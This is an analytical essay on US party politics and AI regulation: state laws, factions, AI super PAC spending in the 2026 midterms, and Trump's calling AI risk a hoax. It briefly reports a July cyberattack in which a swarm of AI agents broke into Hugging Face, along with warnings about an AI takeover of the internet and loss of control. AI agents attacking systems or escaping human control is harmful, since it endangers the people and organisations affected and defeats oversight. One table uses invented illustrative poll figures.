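State officials of both parties agreed more readily when Congress threatened their authority. In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The next month, 17 of the 27 Republican governors asked Congress to remove the moratorium from the budget package.

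These officials could sign the letter without agreeing about AI. Suppose one attorney general wants to prosecute people who make sexual deepfakes, a second wants to check hiring software for racial bias, and a third wants AI companies to report any loss of control over their models. A moratorium would threaten all three plans, so each attorney general would have a reason to sign, even if they thought the other two plans were foolish. A fourth, with no opinion about AI, might sign because attorneys general enforce state laws and don't want fewer of them.

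This alliance helped defeat the moratorium, but it is easy to split because if the federal government leaves some state laws alone, some officials lose their reason to object. The White House has done roughly that by saying it wouldn't target state laws that aim to prevent fraud or protect consumers and children (Fortune, 2026). A Republican governor who mainly wants to protect children from chatbots now has less reason to defend California's right to regulate frontier AI.

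### Laws that both parties pass

The best evidence on recent state laws is Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). He counted 109 AI laws between January and July 1 and compared states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers.

| States that passed such laws | Republican control | Democratic control |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots, 2025 | 0 | 2 |
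| Companion chatbots, first half of 2026 | 8 | 6 |
| Frontier AI safety, 2025 | 0 | 2 |
| Frontier AI safety, first half of 2026 | 0 | 1 |

(The last row counts Illinois, whose legislature had passed its bill by then, but leaves out Connecticut's narrower law.)

Companion chatbots are programs that people talk to as they might to a friend. State laws on them generally require companies to warn users that they aren't talking to a person and to address self-harm and sexual content involving children. California and New York passed the first two of these laws, and Republican states took up the idea within a year. Republican states have not taken up the frontier safety laws that California and New York passed in the same year as their chatbot laws.

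Party probably isn't the only reason some states passed frontier safety laws and others didn't. Only three of the 16 states under full Democratic control had passed one. California is home to most of the leading AI developers, and all three states are large enough that a company can't easily ignore them. A small state might reasonably decide that its own law would add little. But size can't explain why Texas, which is larger than New York, chose a different kind of law.

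The overlap extends well beyond chatbots. Iowa and Washington both restricted health insurers' use of AI, and Nebraska and Connecticut both regulated prices that AI adjusts automatically. Oklahoma passed a law to stop data centers from raising other customers' electricity bills. About 61% of Republican-controlled states and 69% of Democratic-controlled ones had passed some AI law by July. If two more Republican states had passed one, the difference would have disappeared.

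The parties can pass similar AI laws without much cooperation. Only 31% of the AI laws passed in the first half of 2026 had sponsors from both parties, compared with 32% in 2025. Their bills on the same subject can also differ, with Republican chatbot bills more likely than Democratic ones to include strong age checks and parental oversight.

Democrats also introduced more AI bills than Republicans, although Republicans held more than half of all state legislative seats. Of the 260 AI measures Brookings counted in the 2025 state sessions, Democrats introduced 173 and Republicans 84. Most introduced bills never pass, and one legislator can introduce several, so Babwah Brennen's figures are a better guide to what each party is willing to enact.

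By July 1, 29 states had passed AI laws in 2026, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. If pressure from the White House had mainly discouraged Republicans, most of the 21 states without new laws should have been Republican, but they weren't. Ten of the 21 were still in session and could yet pass laws. Utah and Florida may therefore not be typical of how Republican states responded, though pressure could have changed which laws states passed without changing how many states passed them.

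### From broad agreement to binding rules

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found much the same pattern in surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's effects, but Democrats were more supportive of nearly every kind of regulation.

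However, the party gap on whether the government should regulate AI halved between the two surveys, from 32 points to 16. Agreement rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. ChatGPT's release between the surveys may have persuaded many Republicans that there was now something to regulate.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 2021 and 2022 and case studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. In those years neither party was closely associated with AI, and a bill's supporters could present it as part of whatever policy area was least divisive. Cooperation between the parties later became harder as AI got tied to older party disputes, lobbyists became better organized, and legislators moved from mild measures to binding ones. Only about 2% of the legislators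 invited to the survey took part, so the case studies are the stronger evidence.

SB 53 fits this account well. It passed the California Senate unanimously when it mainly protected whistleblowers, and met opposition once it placed duties on companies. Fiefia's bill combined safety plans with child protection, which is popular in both parties, but it still failed. The chatbot laws are a counterexample, since they are binding and both Republican and Democratic states have passed them.

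No newer survey shows whether the gap among local officials kept closing. USC found an 18-point gap among the public in October 2026, close to the 16-point gap among officials in 2023, but the two surveys asked different groups different questions. Local governments clearly have more to do with AI now. In the two surveys of local officials, 57% thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. By July 2026, dozens of cities had temporarily halted data center construction, and a handful had banned it permanently.

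## What divides each party on AI, and what did the 2026 midterms show?

Each party has a faction that wants AI companies to build quickly and another that wants to restrain them. This makes it risky for either party's leaders to take a firm side, which is one reason AI safety has not yet become a party issue. In the 2026 midterms, many Democrats campaigned against data centers, and the party won control of Congress. But candidates' party predicted whether they won much better than which side of the AI industry supported them, so the election is weak evidence of what voters want done about AI.

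### Republicans: China and the technology companies

The Republicans closest to the technology industry include Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI. They see AI as a source of American wealth and military power, and their greatest fear is that China will lead in it. Babin (2026), a Texas Republican who chairs the House science committee, argues in *Trump sees the China threat* that American leadership isn't guaranteed and depends on "smart policy, not government control".

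This faction also argues that regulation protects the largest companies. If complying with a law costs $2 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 20% for a startup with $10 million. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic, which supports AI regulation, of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules that would hurt its competitors. Differing state laws would multiply the cost, so Cruz and Sacks want a single national standard. The argument about startups is stronger against broad laws on how businesses use AI than against frontier safety laws, which mostly exempt small developers.

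Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida distrust the technology companies. This is why Blackburn gave up her 2025 compromise with Cruz. DeSantis said in November 2025 that taking away states' power to regulate AI would be "a subsidy to Big Tech". On this view, blocking state laws is a government favor to the industry because it frees companies from obligations and leaves families to deal with the harm. In the American Conservative article *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, Nicastro (2026) calls the need for a political response to AI increasingly urgent.

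Both groups fear China. In January 2025, Hawley introduced a bill to cut American AI development off from China. They disagree over whether rules for American companies would help China, and whether those companies deserve the freedom they ask for in order to compete.

### Democrats: growth under rules, or a halt

Many Democrats want the AI industry to grow under federal rules. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona accepts the idea of an AI race but says in *The AI Race America Needs to Win* (Kelly, 2026) that the goal must be "creating economic opportunity for all Americans". According to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), business-friendly Democrats would rather have data center developers sign agreements to benefit the surrounding community than ban construction, and would rather pace advanced AI than prohibit it. The case for this approach is that a ban would prevent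 the harm but also give up jobs and tax revenue, and might only move the construction elsewhere.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants to go much further. In December 2025 he called for a moratorium on new data centers, which he said would "give democracy a chance to catch up". His argument is especially strong for data centers because a town can't easily reverse its decision once a company has built one and a power company has expanded to supply it.

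Sanders has also called for public ownership stakes in AI companies. If AI replaces workers, money that used to go to wages will go to shareholders, and a public stake would return some of it to everyone, including people who lost their jobs. But a government that owned part of an AI company would lose money by regulating it strictly. Other progressives prefer taxes, and in August 2026 Representatives Greg Casar and Sara Jacobs proposed a tax-funded program for workers threatened by AI.

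Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to split into more than these two camps. One party insider told them, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." Some Democrats want to start with measures that nearly everyone accepts, such as a federal version of the disclosure rules in California and New York, or limits on addictive features for children. Others have taken up the AI safety groups' demands, including independent audits of frontier models and tighter limits on chip exports.

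Progressives also disagree about whether AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. In February, *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) argued that the left had largely refused to engage with AI seriously, and treated it as something to hate, mock and ignore. By October, Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive running for the Senate in Michigan, was calling for a ban on superintelligent AI and on AI systems that improve themselves. He called AI "the existential crisis of our time". Someone who considers AI mostly hype and someone who thinks it could end civilization might both vote to stop a data center, but only the second would care much about testing AI systems for loss of control.

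### Why divided parties are slow to sort

When an issue splits both parties, a politician who wants to pass a bill has to look for allies in the other party, and Hawley found one in the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Members who work together this way have a reason not to call the other party the enemy on AI.

Voters hear contradictory messages from politicians in the same party. A Republican who follows politics casually might hear Cruz warn against AI regulation and Hawley demand it, and still not know what position Republicans are expected to take. Few Americans in AP-NORC's October poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, the Associated Press reported. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

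Party leaders also tend to keep divisive issues off the agenda, as House Republican leaders did with frontier AI bills. This lets a party avoid sorting on an issue even if its members never agree about it.

Several things could end the stalemate:

- A president or presidential nominee could make one faction's view the party's position and punish members who disagreed. Trump's attacks on AI risk warnings in September 2026 could have had this effect on Republicans.
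- One faction could lose its seats. If Republicans who favor safety rules mostly represent competitive districts, a bad election would remove many of them and leave the party more united against such rules, even if nobody changed their mind.
- AI safety could become part of an older dispute. A Republican who fears losing control of AI but opposes higher taxes would probably vote against a bill that combined model testing with a tax on AI companies.

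Donors could also push the parties apart by giving to only one of them, but in 2026 the two largest networks of AI donors gave to both.

### Two networks for two parties

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of super PACs in favor of light AI regulation, launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. According to Gage, its supporters believe that AI will bring abundance and that regulation would entrench the largest companies and help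 China.

Public First launched a few months later to counter it. Its supporters believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they want binding rules that both parties feel responsible for. Its donors include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave $1 million. Anthropic itself gave $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the nonprofit from using this money on elections, so the donation shouldn't be counted as campaign spending.

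Both networks have a separate arm for each party. Leading the Future supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission, while Public First supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy and Republicans through Defending Our Values. This lets the same donors praise one candidate as a conservative and another as a progressive. They also gain allies in Congress whichever party wins.

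Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, are less interested in having allies in both parties and mostly attacked Republicans. Guardrails Alliance has received money from AI workers and teachers' unions, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. Both want politicians to be embarrassed to accept money from the AI industry. Gage calls them "AI populists" because they object mainly to who controls AI.

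By November 6, super PACs that focus on AI had spent $72.3 million. Those that favor more regulation spent $44.4 million of this, or 61%, so not all of the AI industry's spending was against regulation. The writer Molly White counts a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

Leading the Future entered the midterms with more than $100 million in donations and pledges but struggled to use it. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff protested. This was apparently separate from the $25 million the couple had already given. A representative of Ron Conway, a Democratic donor, said Conway regretted contributing.

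### What the advertisements said

Some of the AI groups' advertisements had little to do with AI. In one, Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had helped write the state's frontier AI law, over his past job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. An advertisement like this can defeat a supporter of AI rules without persuading voters that the rules are bad.

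Others tied AI to the existing fight between the parties. In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group friendly to the industry, praised AI but warned that politicians like Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". Republican voters could conclude from this that regulating AI was a left-wing cause, but the group spent only $81,000 there, too little to have convinced many people.

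The candidates and parties themselves talked more about data centers. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) examines the messages that the House Democrats' campaign committee posts publicly to guide outside groups. In almost half of the key races, those messages mentioned AI or data centers, often to accuse a Republican of backing $80 billion in tax breaks for data center developers. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centers.

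Republicans also used the issue. A Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats for their links to data centers, and Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. Catastrophic risk came up much less often, although one advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. On the whole, voters in both parties heard that data centers were bad, and most heard very little about frontier AI.

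### Where the money was large

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Sledge puts the total a little lower, at $21.3 million. Both totals are over 40% of the $50.7 million that Sledge counts for the two networks in all primaries.

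Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the result was hardly a victory for light regulation. It does show that a network can spend nearly twice as much as its rival and still lose.

The general election race that drew the most AI money was the Senate race in South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future supported the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Estimates of the spending range from $3.2 million in federal filings to $4.8 million in press reports. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) puts it at nearly $4.1 million, including money for Graham's primary runoff. The table uses White's figures for this race and most others.

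| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Public First: about $15 million for Bores; Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $3.2–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| California 11th | Public First: at least $3 million to a group backing Scott Wiener (D) | Wiener won |
| Colorado 8th | You Can Push Back, a safety group: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary; Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Rutinel won |
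| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost to El-Sayed |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
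| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |

Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's frontier AI law, will take a seat in Congress. His San Francisco district was safe for Democrats, so his win doesn't show how AI safety would fare as an issue against a Republican.

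Leading the Future also backed many winners, mostly in safe seats. White argues that technology super PACs spend small amounts on near-certain winners to buy or reward loyalty, and to improve their own win rates. Leading the Future spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who cosponsored the bill to require a way of shutting down powerful AI systems. Spending on a safe incumbent is evidence that a network wants that politician as an ally, but not of voters' preferences.

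### Why crypto's losses don't count against AI

On November 4, White reported that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. This result is hard to read as a verdict on AI because the tally combines two industries and crypto spent far more. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts crypto's total at $170 million out of roughly $250 million.

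Of the nine losses, three involved only crypto money (the Senate races in Ohio and Texas and a House race in Wisconsin), three involved only AI money (the Senate races in South Carolina, Maine and Kansas), and three involved both. In Ohio alone, crypto groups spent more than $64 million trying to defeat the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won. AI groups spent about $7 million across their six losses, roughly a tenth of the $74.7 million the two industries together spent on losing campaigns.

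Even those six losses weren't all defeats for opponents of regulation. Marques, who lost in Alabama, had the support of Public First. White also counts Rutinel's victory in Colorado as a win for the combined industries, although Rutinel's backers wanted stricter AI rules.

### AI, data centers or the national swing?

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in a large national swing and won Senate races in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina. Comparing the candidates whom the two networks supported in each party helps show whether views on AI mattered beyond that swing. Gage names 13 such candidates, leaving out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

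| | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (light regulation) | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First (stronger safeguards) | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |

Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of the 13, compared with only eight for predicting that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose. The clearest case is Florida's 25th District, where Democrat Jared Moskowitz, supported by Leading the Future, beat Republican Scott Singer, supported by Public First.

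The AI populists' perfect record calls for the same caution. Gage credits them with 11 wins in 11 attempts, but that counts Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten candidates they targeted were Republicans, in a terrible year for Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democrat who lost his seat in a heavily Democratic part of Los Angeles. The national swing can't explain his defeat, but a single race is too little evidence to attribute it to AI.

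This comparison would miss any effect that AI had on the swing itself. If anger about data centers helped Democrats everywhere, it would have helped Moskowitz too, regardless of his donors' views. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) argues that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. *Another Repudiation Election* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning research group, attributes the result to a massive rejection of Trump.

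Polls of voters seem to support both readings:

| Poll | Result |
|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October: the most important issue, in the voter's own words | Less than 0.5% named AI or data centers |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October: the most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI |
| Reuters/Ipsos, published on Election Day: limiting data center construction | 42% called it very important or the most important issue |
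| NBC exit poll: AI and data centers | 56% called them a crucial or major factor in their vote |

The results are so far apart because the questions differ. Someone angry about a rising electricity bill will probably name the economy as the top issue, but might call data centers a major factor when a pollster mentions them. Voters can call any number of things major factors, so the 56% doesn't mean that AI changed even one vote in twenty. Most of those voters would probably have chosen the same party anyway.

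Hashim and colleagues conclude that AI played a small but meaningful part in the midterms by adding to concerns about corruption, jobs and electricity prices, all of which favored Democrats. This seems about right. Politicians had good reason to talk about AI, but Democrats would probably have won without it.

The ballot measures are much better evidence of views on data centers, since voters could oppose a data center without choosing a party. Voters went against the data center industry in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large developers seeking tax breaks. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where they are already strong, so the country as a whole is probably less hostile than 40 to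 1. Even so, it would be hard for opponents to win so consistently with only one party's votes.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data center capacity. But rejecting a data center doesn't mean a town supports audits of frontier models. If the company builds the same center elsewhere, the town has protected its water and electricity supply without making AI any safer.

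The election probably matters more for AI safety through its effect on politicians. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of Leading the Future after its losses, which would make it easier for them to vote for strict rules. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But the election was also a setback for bipartisanship, because Public First had spent money to elect more Republicans who favored AI safeguards, and most of them won't be in Congress.

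### The candidates for 2028

Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028. Hashim and Irwin expect its next plan to be much more partisan, which would end the industry's attempt to court both parties. Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive who helped found the group, already considers AI the "number-one issue" of the presidential election. In *Special Edition*, Lehane (2026) compares 2028 with 1932, when Franklin Roosevelt ran for president after industrialization had remade the economy.

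Transformer, a publication about AI policy, published a series called "2028: The AI Election" in December 2026. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), part of that series, profiles eight possible candidates. The Republicans are Vice President JD Vance, Marco Rubio and DeSantis, and the Democrats are Gavin Newsom, Ocasio-Cortez, Jon Ossoff, Harris and Pete Buttigieg.

Vance shares some views with both Republican factions. In a February 2025 speech in Paris, he warned European leaders against burdensome AI rules and promised that American workers would benefit from the technology. He also thinks large companies could use regulation to keep out smaller competitors. When leading AI executives called for government oversight in September 2026, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse". His distrust of the companies leads him to oppose the rules they ask for, while DeSantis, who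 also distrusts them, wants state laws to restrain them.

The Democrats differ too. Newsom can cite the frontier AI law he signed in California, though his rivals can criticize him for vetoing a stricter one. Ocasio-Cortez is close to Sanders's wing of the party. As vice president in 2023, Harris gave everyday harms as much weight as catastrophic ones. She asked about an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, "is that not existential for him?" Buttigieg argued in a 2025 essay that the country was still underreacting to AI. Kelly, whom some polls of the Democratic primary include, talks mostly about jobs and opportunity.

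The series also includes articles by a member of Congress from each party. As Hashim and colleagues summarize them, Moran tells Republicans that to win in 2028 they should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, tells her party that it can't wait until 2028 to deliver the protections voters want. Both assume voters want safeguards. Sean Spicer (2026), Trump's first press secretary, argues in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that Republicans lost ground on AI safety and should put Trump's AI accord into law to win the issue by 2028.

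Transformer's own poll found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. A slowdown is a stronger demand than safeguards and would be harder for Vance or Moran to accept. Voters' support for it may also be less firm than the poll suggests, because support for caution has dropped in other polls when the question mentioned falling behind China. A candidate who promised a slowdown would hear the objection about China throughout the campaign.

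The primaries will strongly influence which faction speaks for each party. If Vance won the Republican nomination and Ocasio-Cortez the Democratic one, voters would hear opposite messages about regulation from the nominees. If Republicans chose DeSantis and Democrats someone closer to the industry, the Republican could be the one promising to restrain AI companies.

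## Did Republicans follow the president when he called AI risk a hoax?

Most Republican voters did not follow President Trump in rejecting AI regulation. Three weeks after he called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax, 61% of them wanted stricter government rules. It is harder to tell whether he made Republicans less afraid of AI. Conservatives' fear of extinction has stayed level since 2023 while liberals' fear has grown, but the two groups probably began to diverge before his posts.

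### Why voters might follow a leader

The standard account of elite cues comes from the political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller argues that most people don't have ready-made opinions. They hear messages from politicians and the news, accept some and reject others, and answer a pollster with whatever comes to mind. People who follow politics closely hear more messages and are better at spotting the ones that clash with their side's views. Someone who pays little attention may accept an argument from the other party without noticing where it came from.

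Leaders affect public opinion differently when they agree than when they disagree. Early in the Vietnam War, leaders of both parties backed it, and the most attentive Americans supported it most, whether they were liberal or conservative. Once the leaders split, attentive liberals turned against the war, while attentive conservatives mostly continued to support it.

In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people to see whether a voter's opinion or choice of candidate came first. In the 2000 election, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. As the campaign drew attention to the plan, voters' opinions of it came to match their choice of candidate, mostly because people adopted the view of the candidate they already preferred, and few switched candidates over the plan.

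In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope directly tested how hearing Trump's position on an issue affects people's own. In January 2017 they asked about ten policies, including the minimum wage. They told one randomly chosen group that Trump supported the liberal position, told another that he supported the conservative one, and didn't mention him to a third. Trump had taken both positions on these issues, so the researchers could truthfully attribute either to him. Because the groups were chosen at random, any sizable difference between their answers had to come from what they were told about Trump.

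Republicans moved toward whichever position they heard Trump had taken. Hearing that he took a liberal position made them more liberal by roughly 15 points on average, and hearing that he took a conservative one made them more conservative by about half as much. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics followed him most. So did people who called themselves conservatives, even when they heard his position was liberal.

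But the people who received a cue learned Trump's position seconds before answering and heard no one argue against it. Outside the experiment, many people never hear what a president posted, especially those who know little about politics, who would be among the most likely to follow him. The 15 points are therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast, although AI might be an exception because most voters had no firm position on it to begin with.

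### The warnings and the posts

The president was responding to two weeks of unusually stark warnings from people in the AI industry. In early September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10% (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

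On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He pointed to AI's growing ability to build its successors and to a July cyberattack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him over the weekend and asked for the government's help with international coordination.

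Trump answered on Monday, September 14. The idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity was "a HOAX", he wrote in a post that ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes. The only guardrail AI needed, he added, was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He gave several reasons:

- China was the only one happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, because slowing down would waste the American lead.
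- No industry's leaders had ever asked for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy, so their motives made no sense to him.
- His administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, so it could handle problems without new rules.

He also appealed to economic growth. He regarded data centers as investments in American strength, and later that month he promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expected to outdo the Industrial Revolution.

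Trump's posts had two features that should make a political cue powerful. He linked the warnings to Democrats, whom he accused of stoking the panic, and he put the warnings in a category his supporters already knew. Basu (2026) points out in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump grouped them with climate change, his impeachments and the investigation into Russian interference. A Republican who had never thought about AI could now place the issue politically without learning anything about it.

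Trump also had allies in the industry. That same day he called Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during a live interview at a technology conference and assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". The week before, Trump's adviser David Sacks had suggested that the alarm about AI was a coordinated campaign, timed for the election and connected to competition from open-source AI.

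Trump thought regulation would ruin the companies asking for it, while Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of wanting rules that would hurt its competitors. These claims seem to conflict, but both could be partly right if strict rules cost every company money but hurt small ones more. A voter who believed either claim had a reason to discount the warnings without examining them.

### Republicans in Congress who disagreed

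Within days, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called the president's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana described "the Terminator risk", that AI systems could become something like an independent species that no longer worked for people. Representatives Ralph Norman of South Carolina and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey, who usually support Trump, disagreed with him on the record. Josh Hawley and Representative Nick Langworthy of New York argued that Congress had a legitimate role in regulating AI.

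Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said AI risk is "not a hoax." In 2025 he had cast the only vote to keep the moratorium on state AI laws in the budget bill. The two positions are compatible, since a person can believe the danger is real and still prefer federal rules, or no rules, to state ones.

A dozen or so lawmakers are only about 5% of the Republicans in Congress, and those who disagree with a president are more newsworthy than those who don't. Five days later, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described Republicans who dismissed apocalyptic warnings about AI as a money grab. These members saw their distrust of the largest AI companies as a reason to disbelieve the companies' warnings, not to regulate the companies.

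Speaker Mike Johnson read the posts more narrowly, saying the president was only telling people "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Many Republicans who wanted safety rules could accept that, because someone can think extinction within a decade is very unlikely and still want companies to test their models.

This disagreement should have weakened the president's cue, on Zaller's account, because the Republicans who follow politics most closely were the most likely both to have seen his posts and to have heard Tillis or Kennedy contradict them.

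### From hoax to outside auditors

Fifteen days after the posts, Trump invited the executives he had criticized to the White House. On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

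Trump also signed an executive order that day, separate from the accord and mostly about terminology. It made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the new name as the start of a new era. The order matters for party cues mainly because it linked AI more closely to Trump.

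The people involved disagreed about how much had changed. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord does mention possible future "laws or regulations", but vaguely.

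On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). In early December the SI Force, as it is usually called, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A White House deadline is much firmer than a moral obligation but weaker than a law, which Congress would have to repeal.

In September, Trump said that the danger from AI was imaginary and that the government didn't need to regulate it. He partly withdrew the first claim when he asked companies to take precautions that would make little sense if there were no danger. The accord was consistent with the second claim. In October, a Republican who thought AI needed outside auditors therefore no longer disagreed with the president, but one who wanted stricter government regulation still did.

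### How to measure a cue

The best evidence of a cue's effect would be an identical question put to both parties shortly before and shortly after September 14. It isn't enough to look at Republicans alone, because the industry's warnings were in the news in the same weeks and probably pushed concern up. Suppose a pollster had found these invented results:

| Worried about human extinction from AI | Before the posts | After the posts | Change |
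|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Republicans | 50% | 52% | +2 points |

Republican concern rose by 2 points, while concern among Democrats, who saw the same alarming news, rose by 10. If Republican concern would have risen as much without the president's posts, the posts held it down by 8 points. This method is called difference-in-differences because it subtracts one group's change from the other's.

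The result assumes that, without Trump's posts, Republicans would have moved like Democrats. But a cue from Trump can also push Democrats in the opposite direction. If 4 of the Democrats' 10 points were a reaction against him, the news alone would have raised concern by only 6 points, and the posts would have held Republicans down by 4 points instead of 8. The party gap would be 8 points in both cases, but in the second, Trump would have produced half of it by alarming Democrats.

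The groups' opinions may also have been changing before Trump posted about a hoax. Gallup (2026) found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had already fallen from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop of any political group. If the "before" poll is a year old, comparing it with a new one will also capture earlier changes like this.

### Liberals, conservatives and extinction

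YouGov has repeated a question about extinction since 2023, and its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the answers by ideology.

| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% | +19 points |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% | −1 point |

In 2023 conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals about extinction from AI, but by 2026 liberals were more concerned by 17 points. This relative shift of 20 points is larger than the effect in Barber and Pope's experiment. It is also the best evidence so far that the parties' near tie on AI in daily life doesn't extend to extinction.

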